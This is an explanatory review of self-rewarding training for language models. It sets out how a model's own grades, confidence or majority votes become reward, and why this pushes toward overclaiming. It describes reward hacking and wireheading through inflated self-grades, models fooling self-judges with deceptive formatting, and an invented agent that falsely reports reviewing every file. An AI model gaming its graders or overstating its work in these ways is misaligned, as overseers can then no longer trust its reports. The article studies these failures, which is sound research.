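# Training AI models on their own reports of success, and the risk that they learn to overclaim

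## How a model's own verdict becomes its training reward

Self-rewarding training methods use a language model's judgment of its own output to determine how training changes the model. The judgment may be a grade that the model writes under its answer, a measure of its confidence, or a vote among several of its attempts. Ordinary training on the same tasks relies on an outside check, such as an answer key, a program run or a human rater. Self-rewarding methods drop some or all of that check, so a model can earn reward for wrong work if it judges the work to be good. The worry is that the model will learn to overclaim, which means reporting more work, success or certainty than the facts support.

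### The training loop

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and reward. For example, a model might be asked "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. The model in training, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible output, so asking it eight times can produce eight different attempts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program compares each rollout's result with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If six rollouts miscalculate 17 × 4 as 58 and end in 398, while two get it right and end in 408, the average reward is 0.25. The correct rollouts score 0.75 above that average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The update then changes the model's parameters to make text like the correct rollouts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. After many such rounds, the policy mostly writes 408.

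The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran this loop at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training on 32 questions per update, with 16 attempts at each question. The average reward for a question's 16 attempts was subtracted from each attempt's reward, and the result was divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Fixed rules set the rewards by checking whether math answers matched the known ones, whether code passed test cases, and, less importantly, whether the formatting was correct. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

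The training loop doesn't record why a rollout earned its reward. Algorithms of this type give every token (a word or word fragment) in a rollout the same credit, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a winning rollout ends with "I have double-checked this result", training makes that sentence more likely along with the arithmetic, whether or not the model checked anything. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far any reward, good or bad, can move the policy.

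Preference training gets a similar effect from comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. Each update raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Older pipelines first trained a separate reward model to imitate the raters, then ran reinforcement learning against it; DPO needs neither step. In the original design, people chose between the two answers, but the procedure is the same when a model chooses. If that model picks 398 over 408, DPO trains the policy towards 398.

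### Where the model's verdict enters

The update rule works with any number as the reward, whatever its source. A self-reward is a number derived from the model's own verdict, its confidence, or the agreement among its answers. The same policy, which answered 398 in six rollouts and 408 in two, shows how each kind of self-reward behaves when the model is confidently wrong.

The most direct variety is the self-grade, a score that the model gives its own output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tests a setup in which the model answers a question and then writes a grade between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. If the correct answer is 408, a rollout with the answer 398 and a grade of 1.0 earns full reward, while one with the answer 408 and a grade of 0.7 earns less. Training updates both the answer and the grade, so the model can raise its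 reward either by getting better at arithmetic or by writing 1.0 every time. The second is far easier to learn, and it earns more than honest grading as long as the model still makes mistakes.

Overconfidence could also produce high grades, so Africa and Ting added an "honest" condition in which the model still states a grade but the answer key sets the reward. In a control condition, the answer key sets the reward and the model states no grade. If grades rise only when they determine the reward, that link is the likely cause. Africa and Ting use "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement that produces a reward. They treat it as a special case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

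With a judging prompt, the model first answers the question, and a fresh prompt then shows the same model the question and the answer and asks for a verdict. The prompt contains no correct answer, which makes the model a reference-free judge. If the model repeats the slip behind 398 during the check and works out 17 × 4 as 58 again, it passes the six wrong rollouts and fails the two right ones. Models also tend to be lenient with their own work. When *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. If all eight rollouts get a 10, none of them beats the average, so the update favours none of them. A judge does more damage when it is lenient towards some wrong answers and strict with some right ones.

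Certainty rewards measure confidence directly from the model's probabilities instead of using its verdict. At each step, a language model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and these methods reward it for concentrating that probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several formulas, including the average sharpness of those distributions and the probability of the whole output. Under most of them, a fluent rollout that reaches 398 without hesitating scores higher than one that reaches 408 after second thoughts. The reward takes no account of the answer itself or of anything the model writes about its own work.

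Majority-vote rewards are based on agreement among a model's answers instead of its confidence. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 rollouts per question, took the most common final answer as a pseudo-label (a model-produced answer used in place of the true one) and gave a reward of 1 to every rollout that agreed with it. In the running example, the wrong answer, 398, wins the vote six to two. The average reward is 0.75, so each 398 scores 0.25 above average and each 408 scores 0.75 below. These are the figures from the answer-key case with their signs reversed. When the majority is right, the vote gives the same rewards as the answer key. The method therefore depends on how often the model's most common answer is correct.

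A model can also write the problems or the tests. In this kind of self-play, the model proposes questions and then learns by solving them. In R-Zero, a system covered in the review by He and colleagues, the proposer gets the highest reward for questions on which the solver's confidence is near 50%, while the solver trains on majority votes. The question about 17 × 24 could then come from the model, with 398 as its official answer. Tests can be wrong in the same way: if the model writes a test that expects 398, a correct multiplication program fails it. Some systems avoid this by running code. Absolute Zero, which the same review covers, has a model invent programming tasks but executes code to establish the reference solutions. A computer that multiplies 17 by 24 returns 408, however confident the model was in 398. Such a check is an external anchor, meaning that the model's judgment cannot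 change its result.

### Why developers want these signals

The most obvious reason to train on a model's verdicts is cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. Many tasks also have no answer key. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. No program can mark the reply, so developers write a list of criteria and have a model apply it. Shafayat and colleagues anticipate problems whose solutions no human knows, where a model could improve only by assessing itself.

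DeepSeek used its own model's verdicts to train a reward model for general helpfulness, but it limited how much it relied on that reward. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers, four times per pair with the order shuffled, and the company kept 66,000 pairs. Although it had good reason to save on labels, DeepSeek preferred fixed rules wherever it could write them. It refused to use learned reward models for mathematics and code because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Fearing the same problem in general tasks, it used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

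The hope behind self-reward is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Sudoku is the standard example. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the researcher Jason Wei notes that filling the grid takes many trials, while confirming a finished one is trivial. For other tasks, checking is no easier. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. The same applies on a smaller scale to 17 × 24, since the obvious check is to multiply again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

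A model's ability to check a task matters more than how easy the task is to check in principle. Song and colleagues measure this ability with the generation–verification gap. They sample many answers from a model, keep those the model itself judges favourably, and subtract the accuracy of the full set from the accuracy of the kept set. A positive gap means that the model's verdicts carry usable information about correctness. On four-by-four sudokus, the 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering by its own verdicts raised that to about 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, although the rules were the same. On trivia questions, even the larger model, which answered 41% correctly, gained less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

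Later work suggests that the trivia result may not hold generally. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. With modest exposure, the models could confirm a fact before they could recall it, but this gap usually closed as exposure grew. When the researchers then trained the models on a new answer, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A judge in that state would accept both the outdated answer and the current one.

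Results on mathematical proofs are more encouraging. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of hard mathematics with human labels for each step, had three models check their own solutions. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would be right only about the correct steps, so the higher score means that the models rejected more bad steps than good ones.

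Training changes the model, so a gap measured at one point may not last. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap shrank to almost nothing after two or three rounds of self-training. It also narrowed when the judge stayed the same and the answering model grew stronger, because stronger models make errors that are harder to spot.

Self-reward is not always easy to distinguish from an external anchor. A paper by He and colleagues classes a model's verification of its own work as an external reward when the task is easy to check. Their example is Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must find an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The puzzle has a definite rule, but a model prompted for a verdict may still misapply it. A calculator would therefore be an external anchor here, but the model's verdict is not, even if the two nearly always agree.

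### A short history

He and colleagues trace certainty rewards to two older techniques for training classifiers on unlabelled data, entropy minimisation (2004) and pseudo-labelling (2013). In 2022 the method STaR had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached a known correct answer, and trained the model on those. Other work that year replaced the known answer with a majority vote, usually for a single round. Constitutional AI, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2022, had a model revise its own answers against written principles and then pick the better of two answers to supply preference data. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a single model write answers, score them with a judging prompt and train on the resulting pairs by DPO, over several rounds. After DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025 how much reinforcement learning could do with answer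 keys, many papers tried to do without the keys. One of them, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), lists rewards from majority voting, from entropy and even from random numbers. Random rewards raised some models' scores on mathematics benchmarks, so an early gain under self-reward is weak evidence that the model's verdicts carried any information.

### Error, miscalibration, overclaiming and lying

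A self-rewarding loop could go wrong in several ways, which an invented example can help distinguish. A user asks a coding agent to review all 40 files of a payments service before release. According to its log, the agent opens only 25, but its final report reads: "I reviewed all 40 files. The refund code handles duplicate requests correctly. I am 95% confident that the service is ready to ship."

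Suppose the agent did read the refund code but misunderstood it. The second sentence is then an ordinary error, a false statement about the software. The third may be miscalibrated. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so checking it requires many reviews that ended at "95% confident". If only 70% of those services were ready, the confidence was too high. The first sentence is an overclaim, and would be one even if the service had no faults. If the agent had instead announced that every test passes when the last test run shows failures, that would be a false success, which is a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts.

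Lying also requires, roughly, that the agent had some internal representation that 15 files remained unopened and wrote the sentence to mislead. The log cannot show this, because the same words could come from poor tracking over a long session or from a habit of ending every review with a tidy summary.

For this reason, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, so an investigator needs only the report and the log to identify an overclaim. They distinguish this from hallucination, which is judged against the input or knowledge of the world rather than the agent's own records. If the agent had listed its findings without mentioning the 15 unread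 files, they would count that as a misleading omission, not an overclaim.

Different types of self-reward affect these failures differently. A majority vote over final answers can make the answer 398 more common, but it rewards a sentence like "I checked this" only when the sentence happens to appear in a rollout that gave the majority answer. A self-grade is itself a report of success, so using it to set the reward means that training rewards the report directly.

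## What the mathematics predicts

### When the stated grade is the reward

When a model's self-grade sets its reward, its best policy is easy to work out. Africa and Ting prove a short lemma about this case. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that an action is always available that earns a reward of 1 whatever the true state of the task, and that honest work earns at most r, where r is below 1. For a self-grading model, that action is writing "1.0" under the answer, and r is the grade that an accurate self-assessment would give.

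The lemma covers long sequences of actions in which later rewards count for less. A reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as one now, a reward two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on, for some γ below 1. A model that claims full marks at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more. Suppose that it instead does one step of honest work and claims full marks from then on. It collects at most r now and γ/(1 − γ) later. The difference is at least

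1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

The advantage of claiming full marks does not depend on the discount γ. Suppose a policy gets 17 × 24 right in two rollouts out of eight, so accurate grades would average 0.25. With γ = 0.9, claiming full marks at every step gives a discounted return of 10, while grading honestly for one step and then claiming full marks gives 0.25 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.25. The advantage is the difference, 0.75, which matches the formula.

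The assumption that r is below 1 matters because, on a question the model always gets right, an accurate grade is already 1 and inflating it gains nothing. The incentive to inflate is therefore strongest where the model fails most. The lemma doesn't constrain the answer, since the reward depends only on the grade. It therefore predicts that grades will be inflated, but not whether accuracy will rise, fall or stay the same.

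This result concerns the best possible policy, but training doesn't search every policy. It shifts probability among outputs that the model already produces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact formula for these shifts. For any trait that can be measured from an output, the change in its average level after an update equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplied each output's probability. (Biologists know this as the Price equation.) If 10% of rollouts have a grade of 1.0 and an update makes each of them 20% more likely, the share rises to 12%. If no rollout has that grade, the share stays at zero, however much reward the grade would have earned.

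A language model rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero, so in practice what matters is how long the best-rewarded output takes to become dominant. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) consider three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which we can read as three possible self-grades. If the policy starts with 5% on the best action and 1% on the second best, it converges quickly. If those percentages are swapped, the second-best action's score at first rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the push on each action is proportional to its current probability. With exact gradients, the policy still converges to the best action eventually. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that this can take exponentially long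 when that action's probability is close to zero.

So the lemma gives the direction in which training pushes the model, but not how long the change takes. For self-grades I would not expect this to take long, since models readily give themselves top marks before any training, and the self-graded reward climbed towards 1 in Africa and Ting's own runs.

Reaching that point wouldn't show that the model reasons about reward, because a habit of writing "1.0" would get the same reward. *Physics of RL*, a post that studies a toy model of this distinction, suggests that more varied training favours reasoning about reward over separate habits, even when such reasoning starts out rare.

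### How a majority vote multiplies the odds

Africa and Ting's lemma leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. He and colleagues keep it in their analysis of majority voting. Let p₀ be the probability that the current policy gives its majority answer, and p the probability after an update. The vote pays 1 for that answer and 0 for any other, so the expected reward is p. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities lie from the old ones. A full update finds the p that maximises

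p − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + 1/β.

The odds of the majority answer have grown by a factor of e^(1/β). Nothing in the derivation refers to whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and that β = 1. The odds of the leading answer are 2 to 3, and each full update multiplies them by about 2.72. Its probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. If the correct answer is the one that started at 35%, its probability falls to 21%, 10% and 4% over the same updates. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, one full update multiplies the leading answer's odds by about 22,000.

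The repetition occurs because He and colleagues measure drift in each round from the current policy. If the penalty always measured drift from the original model, the optimum with β = 1 would be 64% however long training went on. The same formula shows that in self-grading, the penalty weakens the pull towards full marks but doesn't reverse it. With β = 1, a full update still raises the odds of writing 1.0 rather than 0.25 by a factor of e^0.75, or about 2.1.

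He and colleagues then state as a theorem that if the majority answer never changes and its probability rises in every round, that probability converges to 1, and the remaining error shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) each round. These assumptions do not guarantee this, because a probability that goes 40%, 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises in every round but never passes 50%.

The proof in their appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to that round's optimum. This is enough for convergence, but at a different rate. Near certainty, each partial step multiplies the remaining error by about

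1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)),

which equals e^(−1/β) only when η = 1. With β = 1, full updates remove about 63% of the remaining error each time. Steps that go a tenth of the way remove about 6%, so a tenfold reduction takes some 35 steps instead of two or three. (Two of the appendix's inequalities also point the wrong way, because the error shrinks more slowly far from certainty than close to it. Using the rate at the starting point repairs the proof.)

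Plain gradient steps cover a shrinking fraction of the remaining distance. As the majority answer approaches certainty, few rollouts disagree with it, and the gradient fades faster than the error. For a fixed reward and no drift penalty, Mei and colleagues prove that the error falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and that no better rate is possible. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that convergence is slower than geometric for every constant step size. Rad, Filom and colleagues report in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, as DeepSeek did, makes the error fall as 1/t² when the reward is clean.

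The error that He and colleagues measured still seems to shrink geometrically. They trained on four questions, one at a time. In one run, the remaining error fell from 10.2% at step 25 to 1.0% at step 50, a drop of about 9% per step. Their limit seems right for these runs, but the headline rate describes an idealised full update.

The other assumption, that the majority answer never changes, held in those runs, but they used 1,024 rollouts per vote. With few rollouts, an unlucky vote can reward the runner-up. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this changes the final outcome. In its simplest model, the runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that a standard normal random number exceeds the starting gap, measured in units of the votes' accumulated noise. A gap of half a unit gives the runner-up about a 31% chance, and a gap of two units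 about 2%. In the paper's illustration, with eight votes per step and two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. The noise matters only early on. In the paper's experiments, training continued on 1,792 questions after an answer had reached 95%, and none of those questions later switched to a different answer. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves convergence to a single answer in a different way, but it averages over the randomness of the vote, which rules out wins by the runner-up.

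Whether concentration helps depends on the starting policy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when there are only two possible answers, the policy's most common answer is right only if each rollout is more than 50% likely to be right. Adding rollouts to the vote makes it more accurate if the model is above that threshold and less accurate if it is below. A vote of 11 rollouts is right about 75% of the time when each rollout is 60% accurate, and about 25% of the time when each is 40% accurate.

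A more serious objection to the whole analysis is that it treats each question as if the model were trained on that question alone. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that all the questions in a batch update the same parameters. They found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of training therefore depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes add up. If 70 of 100 questions have correct majorities that each push the parameters one unit in a shared direction, and the other 30 have wrong majorities that each push one unit in a random direction, the correct pushes sum to 70 units and the wrong ones to about √30, or 5.5. On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers,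 within measurement error. The batch update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of 76 questions whose majority was wrong.

I think this is a strong reason not to read the sharpening theorem as a forecast for a whole training run, at least early on. It is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, training on true answers still ended ahead in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, so small differences accumulate. Second, the cancellation needs errors that differ from question to question. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule common to all questions did not. Some shortcuts apply to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem would always win its own vote. Writing "1.0" under every answer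 is another such shortcut, so averaging over a batch does not protect a self-graded model from learning it.

The sharpening formula also shows how far a vote can spread a false report that some rollouts already contain. A full update multiplies all rollouts with the majority answer by the same factor, so it preserves the mix of wording among them. Suppose that the model never checks anything, but "I have double-checked this" appears in 30% of the rollouts that reach the majority answer and in 10% of the others. With the majority answer at 40%, the sentence appears in 18% of all rollouts. One full update with β = 1 raises this to 23%, and in the limit it reaches 30%. Soubki and colleagues call this effect hitchhiking. If the sentence were more common among the minority answers, the same training would make it rarer.

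### The gap between the judge and the truth

A judge that reads finished answers can err in two directions, and a simple count shows how the errors combine. Let a be the share of answers that are correct. The judge accepts some wrong answers, at the false-positive rate, and rejects some correct ones, at the false-negative rate. The share it accepts is

a × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − a) × false-positive rate.

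Subtracting a gives the judge–truth gap, as Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives it:

gap = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct, and rejects 3.5% of the correct ones, roughly the rate that Zhou's figures imply. Suppose training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, raising the judge's false-positive rate from 0.65 to 0.90.

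| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 200 | 193 | 193 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 800 | 520 | 720 |
| All answers accepted, of 1,000 | 713 | 913 |
| Judge–truth gap | 51.3 points | 71.3 points |

The model appears to have improved by 20 percentage points, but it solves no more problems than before. The verdicts also barely help to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones any more. The share of accepted answers that are correct fell from 27% before training to 21% afterwards, barely above the 20% expected from picking at random. Zhou measured a similar change in a small Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

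A false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and a false-negative rate can't fall below 0, so the gap is at most 1 − a, which is 80 points here. No judge can accept more than 100% of answers, so this bound isn't really falsifiable when a is the current accuracy, although Zhou says it is. It can be tested if a is instead the accuracy before training and we assume that training doesn't change accuracy. If accuracy fell from 20% to 5%, the maximum gap would rise from 80 points to 95.

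The bound still helps show where self-reward is vulnerable to overclaiming. If a model is right 95% of the time, no judge can overrate its accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The gap can also be negative. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of the wrong ones and rejects a tenth of the correct ones underrates the model by 4 points. High accuracy limits the average exaggeration, but the judge may still approve every wrong answer.

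The formula is an accounting identity, so it can't show that training will raise the false-positive rate. A result by Rad and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They analyse a judge with fixed error rates and find that the outcome depends on the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, training drives wrong answers out, and the judge's errors only slow this down. The judge in the table starts with a difference of 0.965 − 0.65 = 0.315, well above zero.

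The analysis assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that half of the 800 wrong answers are convincing and the judge accepts all of them, while the other half are clumsy and it accepts 30%. The average acceptance rate for wrong answers is still 65%, but convincing errors now have the highest expected reward, at 1.0 against 0.965 for correct answers. Applying the sharpening formula to these rewards, with β = 1, raises accuracy from 20% to 29% over three full updates, because the clumsy errors become rare first. Over the same updates, the false-positive rate rises to 92%. After 50 updates, accuracy is down to about 8%. A judge that is much better than chance on the model's current answers can therefore train it towards wrong ones if the judge accepts one kind of wrong answer slightly more often than it accepts correct answers.

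Requiring several judges to agree filters out fewer wrong answers when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Zhou's result on combining judges covers the case where they do so because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. If three judges each accept half of the wrong answers and their errors are independent, one wrong answer in eight passes all three. Suppose instead that half of the wrong answers are convincing, and that each judge accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge still accepts half overall, but all three accept 0.9³, or 73%, of the convincing ones and almost none of the clumsy ones, about 36% of the total. Once training has made every wrong answer convincing, all three accept 73% of them.

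Zhou proves that if each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises with a shared plausibility signal, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, a panel that requires unanimity accepts at least as many wrong answers as full independence would predict. Under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never turns an acceptance into a rejection, the panel is almost certain to accept a wrong answer whenever every judge is. In Zhou's data, three judges from different model families jointly accepted 55% of the wrong answers after self-play, compared with the 47% predicted by independence.

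Extra judges can still help. The 47% is a floor for these three judges, and a larger or stricter panel has a lower one. The theorem also depends on the shared signal, and the acceptances in Zhou's data were only moderately correlated, at 0.29 to 0.38. It does not apply to a judge with a different source of information. For example, a judge that commits to its own solution before comparing cannot have a false-positive rate above its own error rate as a solver.

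### What the guarantees for self-rewarding guarantee

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a seemingly contrary conclusion, that repeated self-rewarding robustly overcomes a poor starting model. Its reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. In each round, the model samples pairs of responses, and a DPO-style update fits the differences in this reward. The theory thus covers a certainty reward, but not the written scores used in the original *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Fu and colleagues nevertheless present their result as an explanation of why that family of methods works.

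Fu and colleagues define the crucial term, "optimal response", as the response to which the model itself gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. They describe the starting model by a condition number, κ₀, which doesn't depend on correctness either. It is the average over prompts of 1 divided by that highest probability. If a model gives its most likely response a probability of 50% on one prompt and 2% on another, κ₀ is the average of 2 and 50, or 26. A high κ₀ means that the model gives even its most likely response a low probability on at least some prompts.

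Their negative result concerns a single round. For some hard cases, no self-rewarding algorithm can avoid a failure rate of roughly √(κ₀/n), where n is the number of samples and failure means that the new model gives its own likeliest response a probability of 50% or less. The positive result covers T rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

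[1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)] / (γδ√n).

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ measures the smallest lead of that response over the second most likely. Both must be above zero. Fu and colleagues also assume that the family of models in training contains the ideal solution to each round's problem, and that the drift penalty is weak.

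The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, which is the basis for the claim about poor starting models. But c also depends on the starting model, and this limits how large that term can be to begin with. If the model never gives its likeliest response a probability below c, the average of 1 divided by that probability is at most 1/c. So √κ₀ is at most 1/√c, and the shrinking term starts no larger than the term that remains. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ at its maximum of 100, the bracket is 20 after one round, 13 after two, 10.9 after three, and never less than 10. Iterating improves the bound by a factor of two at best. If the starting model gives even its likeliest response a very low probability, c must be small, and further rounds can't remove the effect of a small c on the bound.

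The papers by Fu and colleagues and He and colleagues describe the same shift in probability under different names, so they don't contradict each other. With β = 1, the ideal update for Fu and colleagues' reward squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If we treat each answer to 17 × 24 as a single response, and the model starts with the wrong answer, 398, at 75% and the right answer, 408, at 25%, one round raises the wrong answer to 90% and a second raises it to 98.8%. By the theorem's standard this is a success, because the model has become stable, consistent and confident in its optimal response.

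The guarantee extends to accuracy only if the model's most likely response is also usually the correct one. Suppose that on each of 100 questions the most likely answer starts with a probability of 40%. On 60 questions that answer is correct, and on the other 40 the correct answer is the runner-up, at 35%. The model starts out roughly calibrated, with 38% accuracy and 40% confidence in its most likely answers. If sharpening runs to completion on every question, accuracy rises to 60%, but confidence rises to nearly 100% on the 40 wrong answers as well as the 60 correct ones.

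## Experiments in which the model grades its own answers

### Early gains and how researchers checked them

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the best-known early experiment on self-grading, reported that the method worked. Yuan, Pang and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to follow instructions and grade answers, using about 4,800 examples based on human-written data. In each of two self-graded rounds, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times out of five, taking the average as its score. The best- and worst-scoring answers formed a training pair.

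GPT-4, as an outside judge, preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before the self-graded rounds and 20.4% afterwards. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. The average answer more than doubled in length, which may have helped the model win comparisons. Its accuracy did not improve on tests with answer keys. It fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions.

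The model became slightly better at ranking answers over the self-graded rounds, as its agreement with human raters on pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. A perfect score was still a poor guide to human preference, because human raters had ranked only 43% of the answers that received five out of five from the final model as the best. The design also did little to reward inflated grades. Each training pair depended on which answers scored highest and lowest, so adding a point to every score would have changed nothing. The pairs contained answers but no grades, so training never directly rewarded a generous grade.

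Grades did rise when researchers also trained a model on its own judgments. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a version of Llama-3-8B writes several judgments of an answer, compares them and trains on the ones it prefers. After two rounds, its average score for a batch of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The answers came from the original, untrained model, so only the grading had changed. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Its own answers still improved as judged by GPT-4, with the win rate over GPT-4 Turbo rising from 22.9% to 39.4% after four rounds, so a model can get better at a task while also inflating its reports about it.

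Attempts to repeat the self-rewarding loop on smaller models went less well. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested it on versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about 7 billion parameters, measuring accuracy on five tests with exact answers. Written grades from models of this size lowered performance from the first round, so the main runs used a certainty reward, based on how much more probable training had made each answer. Over two rounds, Llama-2's average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1%, while Llama-3's barely changed, from 80.2% to 80.7%. When an outside reward model with access to answer labels ranked the answers instead, the same loop raised Llama-2's accuracy to 59.4%. Llama-2's decline was therefore caused by how it ranked its own answers, not by repeated preference training itself.

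Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result, with a stricter check, in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They used their method, also called RLSR, to train Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. A frozen copy of the original model judged each solution and saw only the final expression, without the reasoning. A separate program checked the arithmetic exactly and recorded the true success rate, but did not affect the reward.

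Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts. With three of them, the model found ways to get wrong solutions past the judge, such as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, and the self-reward diverged from the true success rate. With the most explicit prompt, performance rose by about 20% over the starting model, as it did when the program set the reward. This is good evidence that a self-judge can work on a task that is easy to check. However, the researchers needed the program to tell which prompt to trust, because the self-rewards looked good even in the runs that had gone wrong.

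Simonds and colleagues then had the model invent its own integration problems, solve them and judge the solutions. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, which they report as an 8% improvement over the starting model. They marked the final answers by hand, so the exam score did not depend on the model's own grading. The exam has only 20 problems, though, so the gain amounts to about one and a half problems. On an easier set of integrals, the judge's false-positive rate rose gradually during training while accuracy improved.

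Several systems limit how much a model's self-grades affect its reward. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent's verdicts on its own steps add a small bonus to a reward based on the outcome. Measured against GPT-5.5, the accuracy of those verdicts rose from 72.6% at the start to 90.1% after 50 training steps. The coding agent in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares only attempts that pass every test, so a generous verdict cannot make a failed attempt count as a success. Even so, its agreement with an outside judge fell late in training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) relies more heavily on self-grading. It reports that, on four sets of open-ended medical and research questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well with its own verdicts as with those of much larger judges.

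*S3Gym* (2026) compared the scores agents gave their own actions with the rewards the environment gave. The agents' scores were only partly reliable, and agents that scored themselves more accurately did not improve more afterward.

### When a higher grade earns a higher reward

Most of these experiments keep the grade out of the text that training rewards, but Africa and Ting included it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, cycled through 100 examples and compared each reward with a running average.

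The true score determined the reward in both comparison conditions. The model wrote a grade in the honest condition, as it did in the self-graded one, but not in the control.

With its own grade as the reward, Llama soon earned about 0.95 on summarisation while its summaries scored about 0.05. In the control condition, they scored about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average true score:

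| Task | Grade sets the reward | Grade has no effect |
|---|---|---|
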